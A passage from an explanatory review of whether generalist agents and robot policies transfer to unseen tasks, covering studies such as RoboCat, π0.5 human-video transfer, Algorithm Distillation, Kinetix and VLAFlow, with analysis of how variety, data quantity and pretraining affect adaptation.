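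This comparison counts against the idea that more variety is always better. The smaller RoboCat training set contained no Atari play, navigation or text, yet the model trained on it adapted better than Gato. The data's relevance may have mattered more than its variety. RoboCat also processes images differently and learns to predict future images, so the choice of tasks may not explain the whole gap. The full RoboCat model averaged 80% on the standard stacking tasks, which it had trained on, compared with 78% for Gato and 79% for a specialist.

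The full model could also adapt to a new body. With a three-fingered hand, it lifted a gear in 56% of attempts after 500 demonstrations and in 86% after 1,000. It fitted toy shapes into matching holes in only 13% of attempts, even after 1,000 demonstrations. For comparison, Bousmalis and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on images and captions. These did very poorly on the new tasks with 1,000 demonstrations per task, while RoboCat did well with 500. Pretraining on robot data probably explains much of the difference, although the comparison networks were also smaller.

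Bousmalis and colleagues report that RoboCat learned new tasks more efficiently as its training data grew and became more varied. This result is relevant to the stronger claim because it concerns new tasks. However, the number of tasks and the amount of data increased together. Fine-tuned copies of RoboCat generated some of the added data by practising new tasks, and their attempts were used in the next round of training.

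*Open X-Embodiment* (2023) extended the approach to many more robots by pooling 60 datasets from 22 embodiments, and trained one policy directly on the mixture without any mechanism for translating between bodies. The policy showed positive transfer, which supports the idea that robots can learn from each other's data. But data from other robots can improve a robot's performance on tasks it has already trained on, so positive transfer between bodies does not by itself show success on unseen tasks.

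### Learning from videos of people

Of these studies, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues' *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* tests breadth most directly. They asked whether a robot can learn from a person's demonstration, and whether that depends on how varied its earlier training was.

People wearing cameras performed four tasks for three to five hours each. Software tracked their hands and converted the motion into the format used for a robot's gripper. This conversion left out opening and closing, which the model had to learn from robots. For each task, the robot data covered a similar one, but not the particular home, objects or goal in the human video. For example, robots had packed eggs into cartons, but only people had sorted them by colour.

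Kareer and colleagues started from six versions of π0.5, each with a different level of pretraining. The lowest level included no robot data. The next four used 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the available combinations of scene and task from the target robots, and the highest added data from many other robots. The team fine-tuned each version twice, once on robot data alone and once on an equal mix of robot data and human video.

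The table gives the broadest model's scores and how they changed with broader pretraining when the team left out the human video. The first two rows are success rates, the third is the share of objects placed correctly, and the last is sorting accuracy.

| Task | New element | Robot data only | With human video | Robot-only trend with broader pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | Home | 32% | 71% | Rises steadily |
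| Tidying a dresser | Home | 25% | 50% | Rises only at the highest level |
| Clearing a table | Objects | 53% | 63% | Rises steadily |
| Sorting eggs by colour | Goal | 57% | 78% | Levels off early |

Human video did not help with 0% or 25% of the robot pretraining. It produced substantial gains at 75% and above, and data from other robots increased them further. On the dresser task, human video did not help at pretraining levels up to 50% and may have made performance worse. A researcher who stopped there could reasonably have concluded that robots cannot learn this task from human video.

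In the egg task, broader pretraining did little to help the model sort without human video, and even the broadest model put eggs into the cartons more or less at random. But it made the model much better at learning to sort from the video. Breadth improved performance in unfamiliar homes and with unfamiliar objects, but for a new goal it only made demonstrations more useful.

Part of the apparent threshold may come from the scoring. The robot earns a point in the spice task only if it places all three bottles. If its success rate per bottle rose evenly from 30% to 60% to 90%, with independent attempts, its task score would rise from 3% to 22% to 73%, making gradual progress look like a sudden jump. The scoring cannot explain the egg result, because the robot earns credit for each egg. The team also ran only 20 to 40 trials per experiment, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of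 roughly 8 to 11 points. The exact point at which transfer begins is therefore uncertain.

Kareer and colleagues looked for shared representations by plotting the model's internal activity on human and robot data in two dimensions. The two kinds of data formed separate groups when the model had little pretraining, and the groups overlapped more as pretraining broadened. This fits the proposed mechanism, but the overlap may accompany transfer without causing it.

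Language accounted for only part of the transfer from human video to the robot. In the spice and dresser tasks, the model generated a short subtask, such as "pick up spice bottle", and then the movements. Training only one of these steps on human video worked less well than training both. In the egg and table tasks, the model generated no subtasks during the test, so what it learned from human video must have affected its movements directly.

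With human video, the robot improved mostly by choosing the right action more often. Errors in choosing an action fell from 39% to 6% in the spice task and from 62% to 23% in the dresser task. Dexterity errors, such as missed grasps, fell only slightly in the spice task and rose from 12% to 26% in the dresser task, perhaps because a robot that attempts the right action more often has more chances to fumble it. In egg sorting, however, most of the reduction was in dexterity errors.

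### Separating variety from quantity

Kareer and colleagues expect transfer from human video to keep improving as pretraining becomes more diverse. Their results make this plausible but do not show that diversity is the cause, because each increase in diversity also added data.

To separate the two, let $S(K, n)$ be a model's score on an unseen task after training on $K$ tasks with $n$ episodes each. The total amount of data is $N = Kn$. The effect of variety alone is the difference between two training sets of the same total size:

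$$B = S(K_2,\, N/K_2) - S(K_1,\, N/K_1), \qquad K_2 > K_1$$

With 10,000 episodes, for example, an experimenter could train one model on 20 tasks with 500 episodes each and another on 200 tasks with 50 each. If the second model did better on new tasks, the amount of data could not be the reason. Comparing 20 tasks with 200 at 500 episodes each would mix the effect of more tasks with the effect of more data, since the second model would have ten times as many episodes.

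RoboCat, Open X-Embodiment and the human-video study all make the mixed comparison. The scaling experiments with Gato and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer avoid this problem only by keeping the training tasks fixed, so they measure the effect of model size but not of variety. Lee and colleagues varied the data in one experiment and found that training on all the recorded play worked better than training on the best 10% of episodes. But they used the same 41 games throughout, for both training and scoring.

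Even a positive value of $B$ could reflect coverage, because a set of 200 tasks is more likely than a set of 20 to include something close to the test task. To distinguish coverage from transfer, the experimenter would also have to remove tasks similar to the test task from both sets, or check whether the gain persists as test tasks become less similar to anything in training. The distinction may not matter to a developer whose users all want similar things, but it is crucial for predicting how a model will handle a task unlike any in its training data.

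Lee and colleagues report an interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results and ignores the top and bottom quarters. It is less sensitive to a few extreme scores, but it can rise while the model makes no progress on its worst games, so a claim of general competence also needs the results from those games.

### Marcus's objection and what has happened since

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to de Freitas's inference from past success. In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, he argued that solving some problems with a strategy does not guarantee that it will solve the rest, and called it "sheer inductive folly" to think otherwise. He pointed out that the image generator DALL-E 2, for example, struggled to draw a red cube on top of a blue one. In his view, neural networks still could not reliably combine familiar parts, a problem critics had described in 1988.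 He also quoted Murray Shanahan, a researcher at DeepMind, who saw very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone would lead to human-level generalisation.

The objection is a sound criticism of Gato's scaling curve, which did not measure performance on new tasks. It is weaker as a prediction that scaling will fail, since expecting an old problem to persist because it has so far is also induction.

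The blog Astral Codex Ten replied that later versions of GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's earlier lists. Marcus agreed that newer models were more likely to answer any given example correctly, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. Settling the dispute requires new problems, since the published examples may have entered the training data.

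Marcus (2025) has since argued, in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, that pure scaling has failed to produce AGI despite investment of around half a trillion dollars. In a later essay, *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, he wrote that AI's biggest conference had vindicated his critique.

More recent results complicate that verdict. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without written instructions. Luo and colleagues explain that a model must discover the rules and the goal for itself. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that supplies a model with observations, memory and tools during a test. The model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's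 own features for managing its context.

These scores are strong evidence that current models can handle some unfamiliar tasks, but they do not show that scale was the cause. The two sides also define scale differently. Marcus was attacking the idea that larger scale might produce AGI without fundamental innovation, whereas de Freitas had included better memory in his list from the start. The 37-point gap between the two harnesses comes from software around the same model. De Freitas could count that software as progress on scaling, while Marcus could count it as evidence that size alone was not enough.

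## The view that adapting to new tasks must itself be trained

Gato learned from recordings of agents that already knew what to do. Supporters of a third view blame this for its poor results on new tasks, because nothing in its training rewarded working out what an unfamiliar task requires. They argue that copying experts on more tasks gives a model more skills, but that it will learn quickly only if it has practised learning in situations where later success depends on what it found out earlier. They agree with de Freitas that broad training matters, but disagree about what that training should include.

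### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

François Chollet, the researcher who created the ARC puzzles from which ARC-AGI-3 descends, drew the underlying distinction in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Skill is how well a system performs a task. The intelligence of a system, on his definition, is "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", assessed "with respect to priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". For one task and one course of training, the core of his formula is

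$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the relevant information a system has before it starts the task, and experience is the relevant information it gains while training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training situations do not provide. The full formula also weights each task by its value and the skill level required, and averages over courses of training and over all tasks in scope.

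Chollet divides by priors and experience because developers with unlimited data or built-in knowledge can raise a system's skill at a task without making it any better at learning. If two systems reach the same score on a new card game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 10,000, they are equally skilled, but the faster one is more intelligent only if it did not start with more relevant knowledge. Gato's 63 million training episodes would therefore count against it on any task they were relevant to.

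All three quantities depend on the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which nobody can compute exactly, so the definition is more useful for designing tests than for scoring systems. It also does not specify how to build an efficient learner. Someone who favours scaling up training could accept the definition and still expect efficiency to emerge from copying enough experts. Whether training must target adaptation is a separate, empirical question.

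### Making exploration pay

An invented example shows how copying experts can fail to teach a network to search. One of five boxes holds a prize, which stays there for five attempts, and the player opens one box per attempt. An expert who knows the location opens the right box every time. Across many such games, the expert opens each box equally often, so a network that copies single expert episodes picks at random and wins once per game on average. A player who rules out empty boxes and returns to the prize after finding it wins three times on average. The expert recordings contain no example of this strategy, because the expert never opens an empty box.

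Reinforcement learning can reward the better strategy if it counts all the attempts together:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{T \sim p(T)}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t} r_{k,t}\right], \qquad a_{k,t} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \text{everything since attempt 1})$$

Here $T$ is a task drawn from the training distribution, $K$ is the number of attempts, and $r_{k,t}$ is the reward at step $t$ of attempt $k$. Opening an unpromising box can now raise the total reward, because the policy can use the result in later attempts. The weights stay fixed during the five attempts, so any improvement comes from the history in the model's input.

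DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023) applies this idea to a very large space of tasks. A program generates each task by combining three-dimensional terrain, objects, goals and rules for what happens when objects touch. Some of the rules are hidden from the agent. The agent makes several attempts at each task, keeping its memory when the world resets between them. Training concentrates on tasks that are neither trivial nor hopeless for the current agent. On new tasks from the same generator, the agent experiments in early attempts, and in later ones it uses what it found. It improves about as quickly as people do.

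Algorithm Distillation, which Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2022, trains a network to learn across attempts without using reinforcement learning on the network itself. A reinforcement learning algorithm first trains a separate agent on each of many tasks, and the researchers record each agent's progress from beginner to expert. They cut these recordings into long sequences that span several episodes in their original order, and train a transformer to predict each action from everything before it in the sequence. On a new task, the transformer's input is the record of its own attempts.

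The loss has the same form as Gato's, but each prediction depends on a different kind of history. Later actions in these sequences are better than earlier ones, so to predict them well, the network must infer what the learner had discovered by then. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer also trained on every stage of other agents' learning, but each of its sequences stayed within one episode, so none showed improvement from one attempt to the next.

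### Several demonstrations of the same level

A simpler method puts expert demonstrations in the input instead of a learner's early failures. Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, trained a transformer on 12 tasks from MiniHack, a set of small dungeon puzzles, and tested it on four others. The Adaptive Agent, by comparison, trained on billions of tasks. Each MiniHack task has many levels with different layouts. A training sequence contained eight expert episodes from one level, and the model learned to predict every action. At test time it received up to seven expert demonstrations of a level from a new task, then played that level with its weights fixed.

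Raparthy and colleagues tested whether the grouping of episodes mattered by training two transformers on expert play from 100,000 levels of one task, in which the player crosses six rooms. One was trained on sequences containing a single episode, and the other on sequences containing several. Both were then given one demonstration of Labyrinth, a maze task absent from training. The multi-episode model scored an average of 0.780 and the single-episode model −0.323. Reaching the goal adds 1 to the score and each collision with a wall subtracts 0.01, so −0.323 is roughly what an agent would score by hitting walls 32 times and never reaching the goal.

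Both models had the demonstration in their input, but only one had learned to use it. In single-episode training, the context for the action at step $t$ is

$$c_t = (s_0, a_0, \dots, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

where $s$ is a state and $a$ an action. An agent seldom returns to a state it has already visited in the same episode, so looking back rarely reveals the right move. The network can reduce its loss more easily by storing suitable behaviour for the training tasks in its weights, which is of little use in a new task. In multi-episode training, with one earlier episode, the context becomes

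$$c_t = (s^0_0, a^0_0, \dots, s^0_T, a^0_T,\; s^1_0, a^1_0, \dots, s^1_{t-1}, a^1_{t-1})$$

The earlier episode probably includes the current corridor or junction, along with the expert's action there. Retrieving that action reduces the loss, and the same retrieval also works in an unfamiliar maze. Raparthy and colleagues found that this ability grew with the share of training sequences containing at least two episodes from the same level.

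This may also explain why Gato's prompts did not teach it to learn from demonstrations. The prompts only had to identify the task and did not have to contain the right action for the current step.

Exact copying cannot explain all of the MiniHack results. The game sometimes repeated the player's previous action instead of taking the chosen one, which could push the transformer off the demonstrated route. The transformer outperformed a lookup table that found the current state in a demonstration and copied the expert's action. Training with these random repeats led to better results on new tasks than training without them, even when the new tasks had none.

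However, the demonstrations came from the same level the model then played. In a maze, for example, they showed the route, so the model had to follow it and recover from mistakes but did not have to discover the goal or the rules. A harder test would demonstrate the task on one level and then have the model play another.

For eight test tasks, Raparthy and colleagues also compared the model's score with how often it took the demonstrated action in states that appeared in the demonstration.

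| Test tasks | Score | Match with demonstration | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth, Memento-F2 | High | High | The model uses the demonstration |
| MazeWalk-15, MazeWalk-45 | Fairly high | Low | It relies on a smaller version of the maze from training |
| River-Narrow, Memento-F4 | Low | High | One mistake can make the task impossible |
| Lava-Crossing, Hide-N-Seek-Big | Low | Low | Neither the demonstration nor earlier training helps |

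Only Labyrinth and Memento-F2 clearly show a model succeeding at a new task by learning from its input. The appendix also lists River-Narrow among the training tasks, so it may not have been new.

### How many tasks are enough

Performance on new MiniHack tasks improved as the number of training tasks rose from one to eight, then levelled off at 12. This does not show that eight tasks are enough, because the set of 12 left out two tasks from the set of eight, and about half of the 12 are versions of the same multi-room puzzle.

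Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of the number of training tasks in a much simpler setting, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. The model sees up to 16 examples, each an input $x$ and an output $y = w \cdot x + \text{noise}$, and predicts the output for each new input from the examples before it. They drew $M$ lists from a normal distribution, trained a transformer on those alone, and tested it on new lists from the same distribution.

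The network could solve the training tasks by remembering all $M$ lists and averaging them according to how well each fits the examples:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{list}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad E_i = \sum_j (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. It could also use ridge regression, which estimates the numbers directly from the examples without any stored list:

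$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Here $X$ holds the example inputs, $y$ holds their outputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The two methods differ on new tasks. For example, each task could be a single number, with only 1 and 4 covered in training. Given enough examples of a new task, 2, the first method would settle on 1, the nearest value from training, while ridge regression would approach 2.

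With few training tasks, the transformer behaved as if it had memorised the list of them and did badly on new ones. Above a threshold of roughly 16,000 to 33,000 tasks, it behaved like ridge regression and solved new tasks almost as well as possible. The total amount of training data stayed the same as the number of training tasks, $M$, grew, so each task had fewer examples. This isolates the effect of task variety, which the robot studies did not do. Using the memorised list remained the best possible method for the training tasks at every value of $M$, so the transformer generalised only because it did not fit its training distribution perfectly.

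The result supports one part of the argument for scale, that a much larger set of tasks might produce adaptation even if a small set does not. But the threshold can't tell us how many games or robot tasks an agent needs. All the regression tasks have the same linear form, and the new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. The model is also given its examples, so it does not have to explore, and a bad prediction never makes the next one harder.

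### Language-model agents in absent environments

Recent work applies these ideas to language models, which have already learned a great deal about the world from pretraining. Even if an environment was absent from an agent's reinforcement learning, its rules may appear many times in the underlying model's pretraining text.

The view that adapting to new tasks must itself be trained almost certainly holds for Minesweeper, one of the games studied in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025). The paper's agent is not told the rules. It regularly reviews its games to rewrite a rulebook and a list of strategies, which it consults in later games, while reinforcement learning on wins and losses trains the model's weights. After training on Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, the agent played Minesweeper with fixed weights, so it could adapt only by rewriting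 its notes. It won 46.9% of games, close to the 53.5% won by an agent trained on Minesweeper.

The 25.8% baseline comes from the original language model, which received the correct rules but did not keep notes. The comparison therefore mixes the benefits of training on Frozen Lake and keeping notes. To separate them, Wang and colleagues would need to let the original model keep notes too.

A bolder claim is that playing games improves mathematics. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to play noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and a negotiation game against itself. An earlier method, SPIRAL, rewards only wins. STRATAGEM changes the learning signal to

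$$A_{\text{mod}} = A_{\text{game}} \cdot \varphi + 0.2\,\psi$$

where $A_{\text{game}}$ measures how much better the result was than expected, $\varphi$ scores how abstract the model's reasoning was, and $\psi$ scores whether it developed over the game. GPT-4 assigns both scores. The table gives percentages of correct answers on tests of mathematics (the first three), science and programming.

| Test | Untrained model | SPIRAL | STRATAGEM, poker only | STRATAGEM, all three games |
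|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 65.8 | 71.0 | 76.6 | 76.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 57.5 | 60.0 |
| GPQA | 30.6 | 36.4 | 37.2 | 38.2 |
| HumanEval | 67.9 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 77.9 |

The gains over the untrained model are real, but they may not come from what the games teach. GPT-4 was instructed to favour reasoning that would apply to mathematics and coding, so it may have prepared the model for the tests directly. The prompt during play also asked for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed final answer, as the mathematics tests do, and a model without instruction training could gain just by learning to follow those instructions. Poker alone produced most of the improvement, which suggests that the variety of games mattered little. The doubling on AIME 2024 amounts to three more correct answers if the test had its usual 30 questions.

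SPIRAL better tests the effect of training on games alone, since it rewards only winning. It improved several scores substantially, but left the AIME 2024 score unchanged and lowered the AMC 2023 score. Feng and colleagues also tested both methods on three unfamiliar games, where STRATAGEM did better. They report only ten matches per game and no result for the untrained model, so this comparison cannot show whether either method transferred.

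Gato's loss ignored observations, whereas *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trains a language model to predict them. Given the history and an action, such as a terminal command, the model predicts how the environment will respond. The Qwen Team then ran the model as an agent, without further training, and compared it with its own earlier checkpoint, which is a more direct baseline.

| Benchmark | In the training domains? | Before | After |
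|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Yes | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | Yes | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| Claw-Eval (everyday computer work) | No | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench (everyday computer work) | No | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4 (calling software functions) | No | 62.3 | 71.3 |

Better prediction is a plausible cause. On Terminal-Bench, when the agent's written reasoning explicitly forecast the environment's response, the forecast was right 78.3% of the time after training, up from 69.9%. In one task, the agent got the same mail server error before and after training. After training, it correctly predicted that changing the delivery route would not help, because the server rejected the recipient at an earlier stage, and it fixed the right setting.

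Some of the absent benchmarks are closer to the training data than they appear in the table. On BFCL, the largest gain was 15.5 points on web search, and the training domains included both search and tools that the model calls in a structured format, much like software functions. The size of the gains also depends on the starting checkpoint. On the two benchmarks of everyday computer work, *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports scores of 65.4 and 47.9 for the regular model of the same size, close to the improved scores in the table. World-model training clearly helped the weaker checkpoint, but the developer's usual training seems to have achieved about as much.

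A second experiment in *Qwen-AgentWorld* found almost no transfer. The team trained a separate agent in a simulator run by the world model, then tested the agent on real software. On Tool Decathlon, a set of tasks across 32 applications, its score fell from 32.4 to 31.5. The score rose to 36.1 only when detailed instructions specified what the simulator should conceal, which errors it should produce and what state the software was in. Practice in many environments did not help when the simulated responses were too inaccurate.

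### Does adaptation extend beyond the trained family?

Critics can accept that these methods teach models to adapt and still object that the adaptation works only within the family of tasks used in training. The original problem of whether a model can do an unseen task then returns as the problem of whether it can adapt to an unseen family of tasks.

Much of the evidence fits this objection. The Adaptive Agent's training and test tasks came from the same generator. Kinetix trains agents on random two-dimensional physics puzzles and tests them on hand-designed levels, but those levels fall within the space its generator covers. Raparthy and colleagues point out that Algorithm Distillation's new tasks kept the same kind of world and the same controls as the old ones and changed only the rewards.

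In one robot study, changing the training objective brought a large but narrow benefit. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Robot Manipulation with Multimodal Prompts through Pretraining and Multi-task Fine-tuning*, turned recorded robot episodes into an exercise in which the model sees the images from a whole episode and must reproduce the actions. Ordinary imitation training does not teach this, because it hides future images from the model. On three new tasks that included a demonstration in the prompt, a model trained by imitation alone succeeded in 0.7% of attempts, and adding the exercise raised this to 36.2%.

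However, the new tasks resembled the exercise, and the researchers reworded two of the prompts to bring them closer to it. On the benchmark's standard set of four new tasks, the exercise raised average success from 49.1% to 59.1%. One of the four, Follow Motion, is essentially the exercise, and success on it rose from 0% to 41%. That alone adds about 10 points to the average, so average success on the other three tasks did not improve.

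The language-model results are the best evidence against the objection, since predicting a terminal's output and organising someone's files are different tasks. Pretraining on text may still supply what the two have in common. Models also score highly on the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, but we can't tell from the scores which part of training produced the ability.

Language models are also evidence against the claim that developers must deliberately train adaptation. GPT-3 could learn from examples in its prompt although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Chan and colleagues (2022) offer a partial explanation. They found that such learning arises when related items cluster together in the training data, as they do in ordinary text. An article that introduces an unfamiliar name usually repeats it, so a model that uses the earlier text predicts the next word better. If this explanation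 is right, training on text already encourages adaptation without anyone having planned it, whereas training on recordings of robots and games does so only if researchers arrange the recordings so that related items cluster.

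## Does earlier training on other tasks beat starting from scratch?

Earlier training on other tasks beats starting from scratch in most matched comparisons. The size of the benefit depends on how similar the new task is to the old ones and how much data is available for it. Fine-tuning is also the first point on which the three views differ. On the storage view, only tasks very similar to the training tasks should benefit. Supporters of breadth expect less similar tasks to benefit too, while people who think a network must be trained to adapt expect less from one that has only copied experts.

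In robotics, even the comparison network trained "from scratch" may start with components already trained on internet images and text. When *VLM4VLA* (2026) replaced the weights of such components with random ones, success on a simulated robot benchmark fell from around 50% to between 14% and 18%. The training settings stayed the same, which may have put the random networks at a disadvantage, because settings that suit fine-tuning may not suit training from random weights. Most of the robot results below therefore measure what earlier robot data adds to a network that can already interpret images.

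### New tasks close to the old ones

In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) trained an agent by reinforcement learning on randomly generated physics puzzles. In every puzzle, the agent must use the motors and thrusters provided to make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping it away from red ones. After 5 billion training steps, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the agent on each of several larger, hand-designed levels. For comparison, they also trained a new agent from scratch on each level. The puzzle generator could have produced these levels too, so they are not far from the training puzzles.

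Fine-tuning did better overall than training from scratch. On Hopper-Hard and Walker-Hard, two levels with simulated legged bodies, the fine-tuned agents learned to reach the goal, while agents trained from scratch could not do so reliably. But on Thruster-Large-Obstacles, the fine-tuned agents learned more slowly.

On a level called Car-Ramp, a pretrained agent learned a task that an agent trained from scratch did not. The car has to drive away from the goal first, which lowers its reward, to gain enough speed to jump a gap. The agent trained from scratch never reached the goal in a billion steps. The pretrained agent succeeded in about 5% of attempts before any fine-tuning, and a little fine-tuning made it reliable. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes occurs, so the agent trained from scratch had no success to learn from. An agent that succeeds 5% of the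 time sees its first success after 20 attempts on average. Matthews and colleagues stress that they saw pretraining make this difference on only 2 of their 74 handmade levels.

Demonstrations remove much of this difficulty because they show the learner what success looks like. The Toyota team's study, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, measures what pretraining adds when demonstrations are available. The team pretrained a policy on about 1,700 hours of robot data, roughly a third from its own 532 tasks and the rest from public collections. For each test task, it then fine-tuned a copy of this policy and, for comparison, trained a policy of the same design on the same demonstrations without the robot pretraining.

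The person running the physical trials did not know which policy was in control. The policies ran in random order from the same starting scene, and the operator used an image overlaid on the camera view to put the objects back in place. The team ran 50 physical or 200 simulated trials for each combination of task, policy and condition. It counted a difference between policies only if the difference was statistically significant at the 95% level after correcting for the number of policies compared. The table gives the number of tasks on which the pretrained and fine-tuned policy had a detectably higher success rate. The changed conditions include new lighting, textures and camera positions.

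| Test tasks | Usual conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 simulated tasks that were in the pretraining data | 3 (worse on 1) | 10 (worse on 1) |
| 3 unseen simulated tasks in familiar scenes | 2 | 3 |
| 5 unseen simulated tasks, long and in an unfamiliar scene | 3 | 1 |
| 5 unseen physical tasks, long | 2 | Not tested |

Both policies often failed on the long tasks, and two low success rates are hard to tell apart, so the lower counts there don't show that pretraining helped less. When the team gave credit for each completed step, the pretrained policy was ahead on four of the five long tasks in every condition tested. On familiar tasks, pretraining helped mainly when conditions changed, so a comparison under ideal conditions would have missed most of its benefit.

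The team trained each policy only once, so the statistics cover chance variation between trials but not between training runs. One of the two losses looks like a defect in a particular network, because the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 trials of a task that involves turning a cup upside down. After testing, the team also found that a coding error had scaled some of the pretraining data wrongly. A smaller check suggested that the error had mostly hurt the pretrained policy under changed conditions, so the study may slightly understate the benefit of pretraining.

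### A new game

A new game usually differs more from the training tasks than a new puzzle from the same generator does. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 40,000 hours of public video from more than 1,000 games. They chose videos that show a live picture of the player's gamepad, and used a second network to read the button presses and joystick positions from it. NitroGen learned by behaviour cloning to produce the next 16 actions from a single image. It takes no instructions and has no memory of earlier images.

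Magne and colleagues pretrained the network on all games but one, then fine-tuned it on the missing game. They compared it with a network of the same architecture trained from scratch on that game, using the same data and computing budget. That budget excludes pretraining. They tested two games, a roguelike (a dungeon game, usually with randomly generated levels) and a three-dimensional action role-playing game. Averaged over several amounts of data, pretraining improved task completion by 10% on the roguelike and 25% on the role-playing game. Pretraining should matter most when there is little data to train on. With 30 hours of data from the role-playing game, the gain was 52% for combat, 25% for navigation and 5% for tasks built on mechanics specific to that game.

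All of these are relative gains:

$$g = \frac{S_{\text{pretrained}} - S_{\text{scratch}}}{S_{\text{scratch}}}$$

A 52% relative gain could mean a rise from 10% to 15.2% or from 50% to 76%. In the first case the agent still fails most of the time. When the base rate is low, a small absolute change produces a large relative one, and that change may be due to chance. Magne and colleagues used five attempts per task when they tested NitroGen without fine-tuning. With so few attempts, one extra success can turn two into three, a gain of 50%. A larger relative gain can also be a smaller absolute one. A 25% gain from 60% adds 15 percentage points, while a 52% gain from 20% adds about 10.

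Magne and colleagues attribute the difference between the games to how similar each is to the training data. Action role-playing games make up 35% of the training hours, while the roguelike's look and rules are less common. This explanation is only plausible, because the comparison includes just one game of each kind. The results within the role-playing game support it better, because the same network gained most on combat and navigation, which many games share, and least on mechanics that other games lack. The training data still included other games in the same genre as the title left out, so NitroGen shows transfer to a new game of a familiar kind.

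### How much data the new task supplies

Pretraining helps most when demonstrations are scarce. On one physical task, setting a breakfast table, the Toyota team's pretrained policy did better with 15% of the demonstrations than one trained from scratch did with all of them. Overall, the team estimates that pretraining reduces the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of three to five.

The team also pretrained versions on 25%, 50% and 100% of its own tasks, and on all of them plus the public data, then fine-tuned each version on the five long simulated tasks. With 15% of the fine-tuning data, performance rose with each increase in pretraining, and the tests showed a difference between every pair of versions and between each version and the policy trained from scratch. The team suggests that a smaller pretraining set may be enough when there is plenty of fine-tuning data. It saw no sudden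 threshold like the one Kareer and colleagues found with human video. But removing tasks also removed data, so neither experiment can separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

The advantage of pretraining normally shrinks as data on the new task accumulates, because a network trained from scratch can learn from that data what the pretrained network learned earlier. The advantage can also reverse. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), a study of language models, found that small pretrained models with abundant fine-tuning data ended up worse than models trained from scratch, even when the data was 10 or 100 times what a model of that size could make good use of. The paper calls this "ossification", meaning that pretraining leaves the weights in a position from which further training does not fully recover. Better settings might have fixed the problem, and larger models might not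 have it.

Starting from scratch also takes less computation if only one task matters. The Toyota policies share one design, so the number of training examples each processed is a rough measure of the computation it used. For a physical task, the policy trained from scratch processed 32 million examples and the fine-tuned one 9.6 million, but pretraining had already used about 123 million. Fine-tuning saves 22.4 million examples per task, so pretraining reduces total computation only if there are at least six tasks. With the shorter training used for simulated tasks, there must be at least 26. These figures leave out the work of collecting the pretraining data, and the team did not look for the fewest steps that either policy needed.

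### When earlier training does harm

Earlier training may not help if the old and new data have little in common. In *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024), more pretraining steadily improved language models' predictions on every new dataset except the genome of a house cat. If earlier training makes a network worse at a new task, the difference in data is not enough to explain it, since the network could in principle ignore what it had learned before.

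*VLAFlow* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test in robotics. It pretrained vision-language-action models on about 5,000 hours of mixed robot data and fine-tuned them for two simulated robots, WidowX and the one used for Google's RT-1. The baselines had the same architecture and fine-tuning but no robot pretraining. One pair of models learned only to predict actions, while the other also learned to predict a compressed form of what the camera would see next. The table gives success rates in percent.

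| Training objective | Robot pretraining | WidowX | RT-1, standard images | RT-1, varied images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | No | 59.6 | 75.7 | 60.4 |
| Actions only | Yes | 65.9 | 68.2 | 55.5 |
| Actions and future images | No | 71.9 | 75.2 | 51.6 |
| Actions and future images | Yes | 74.5 | 86.7 | 71.1 |

When the model predicted only actions, pretraining helped on one robot and hurt performance on the other, RT-1. When the model also predicted future images, pretraining on the same data helped on both. So the data was useful for RT-1, but the model trained only on actions had failed to extract what the robots had in common.

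Xia and colleagues attribute the harm to differences between the robots' bodies, action formats, control frequencies and tasks. Suppose two robots both move a cup to the left, but one takes 5 commands per second and the other 50. The correct commands differ about tenfold in size, although the cup moves the same way. A network trained only on the commands may learn a separate pattern for each robot, and fine-tuning then has to undo the wrong one. Predicting the resulting image gives the network a target that the two robots share.

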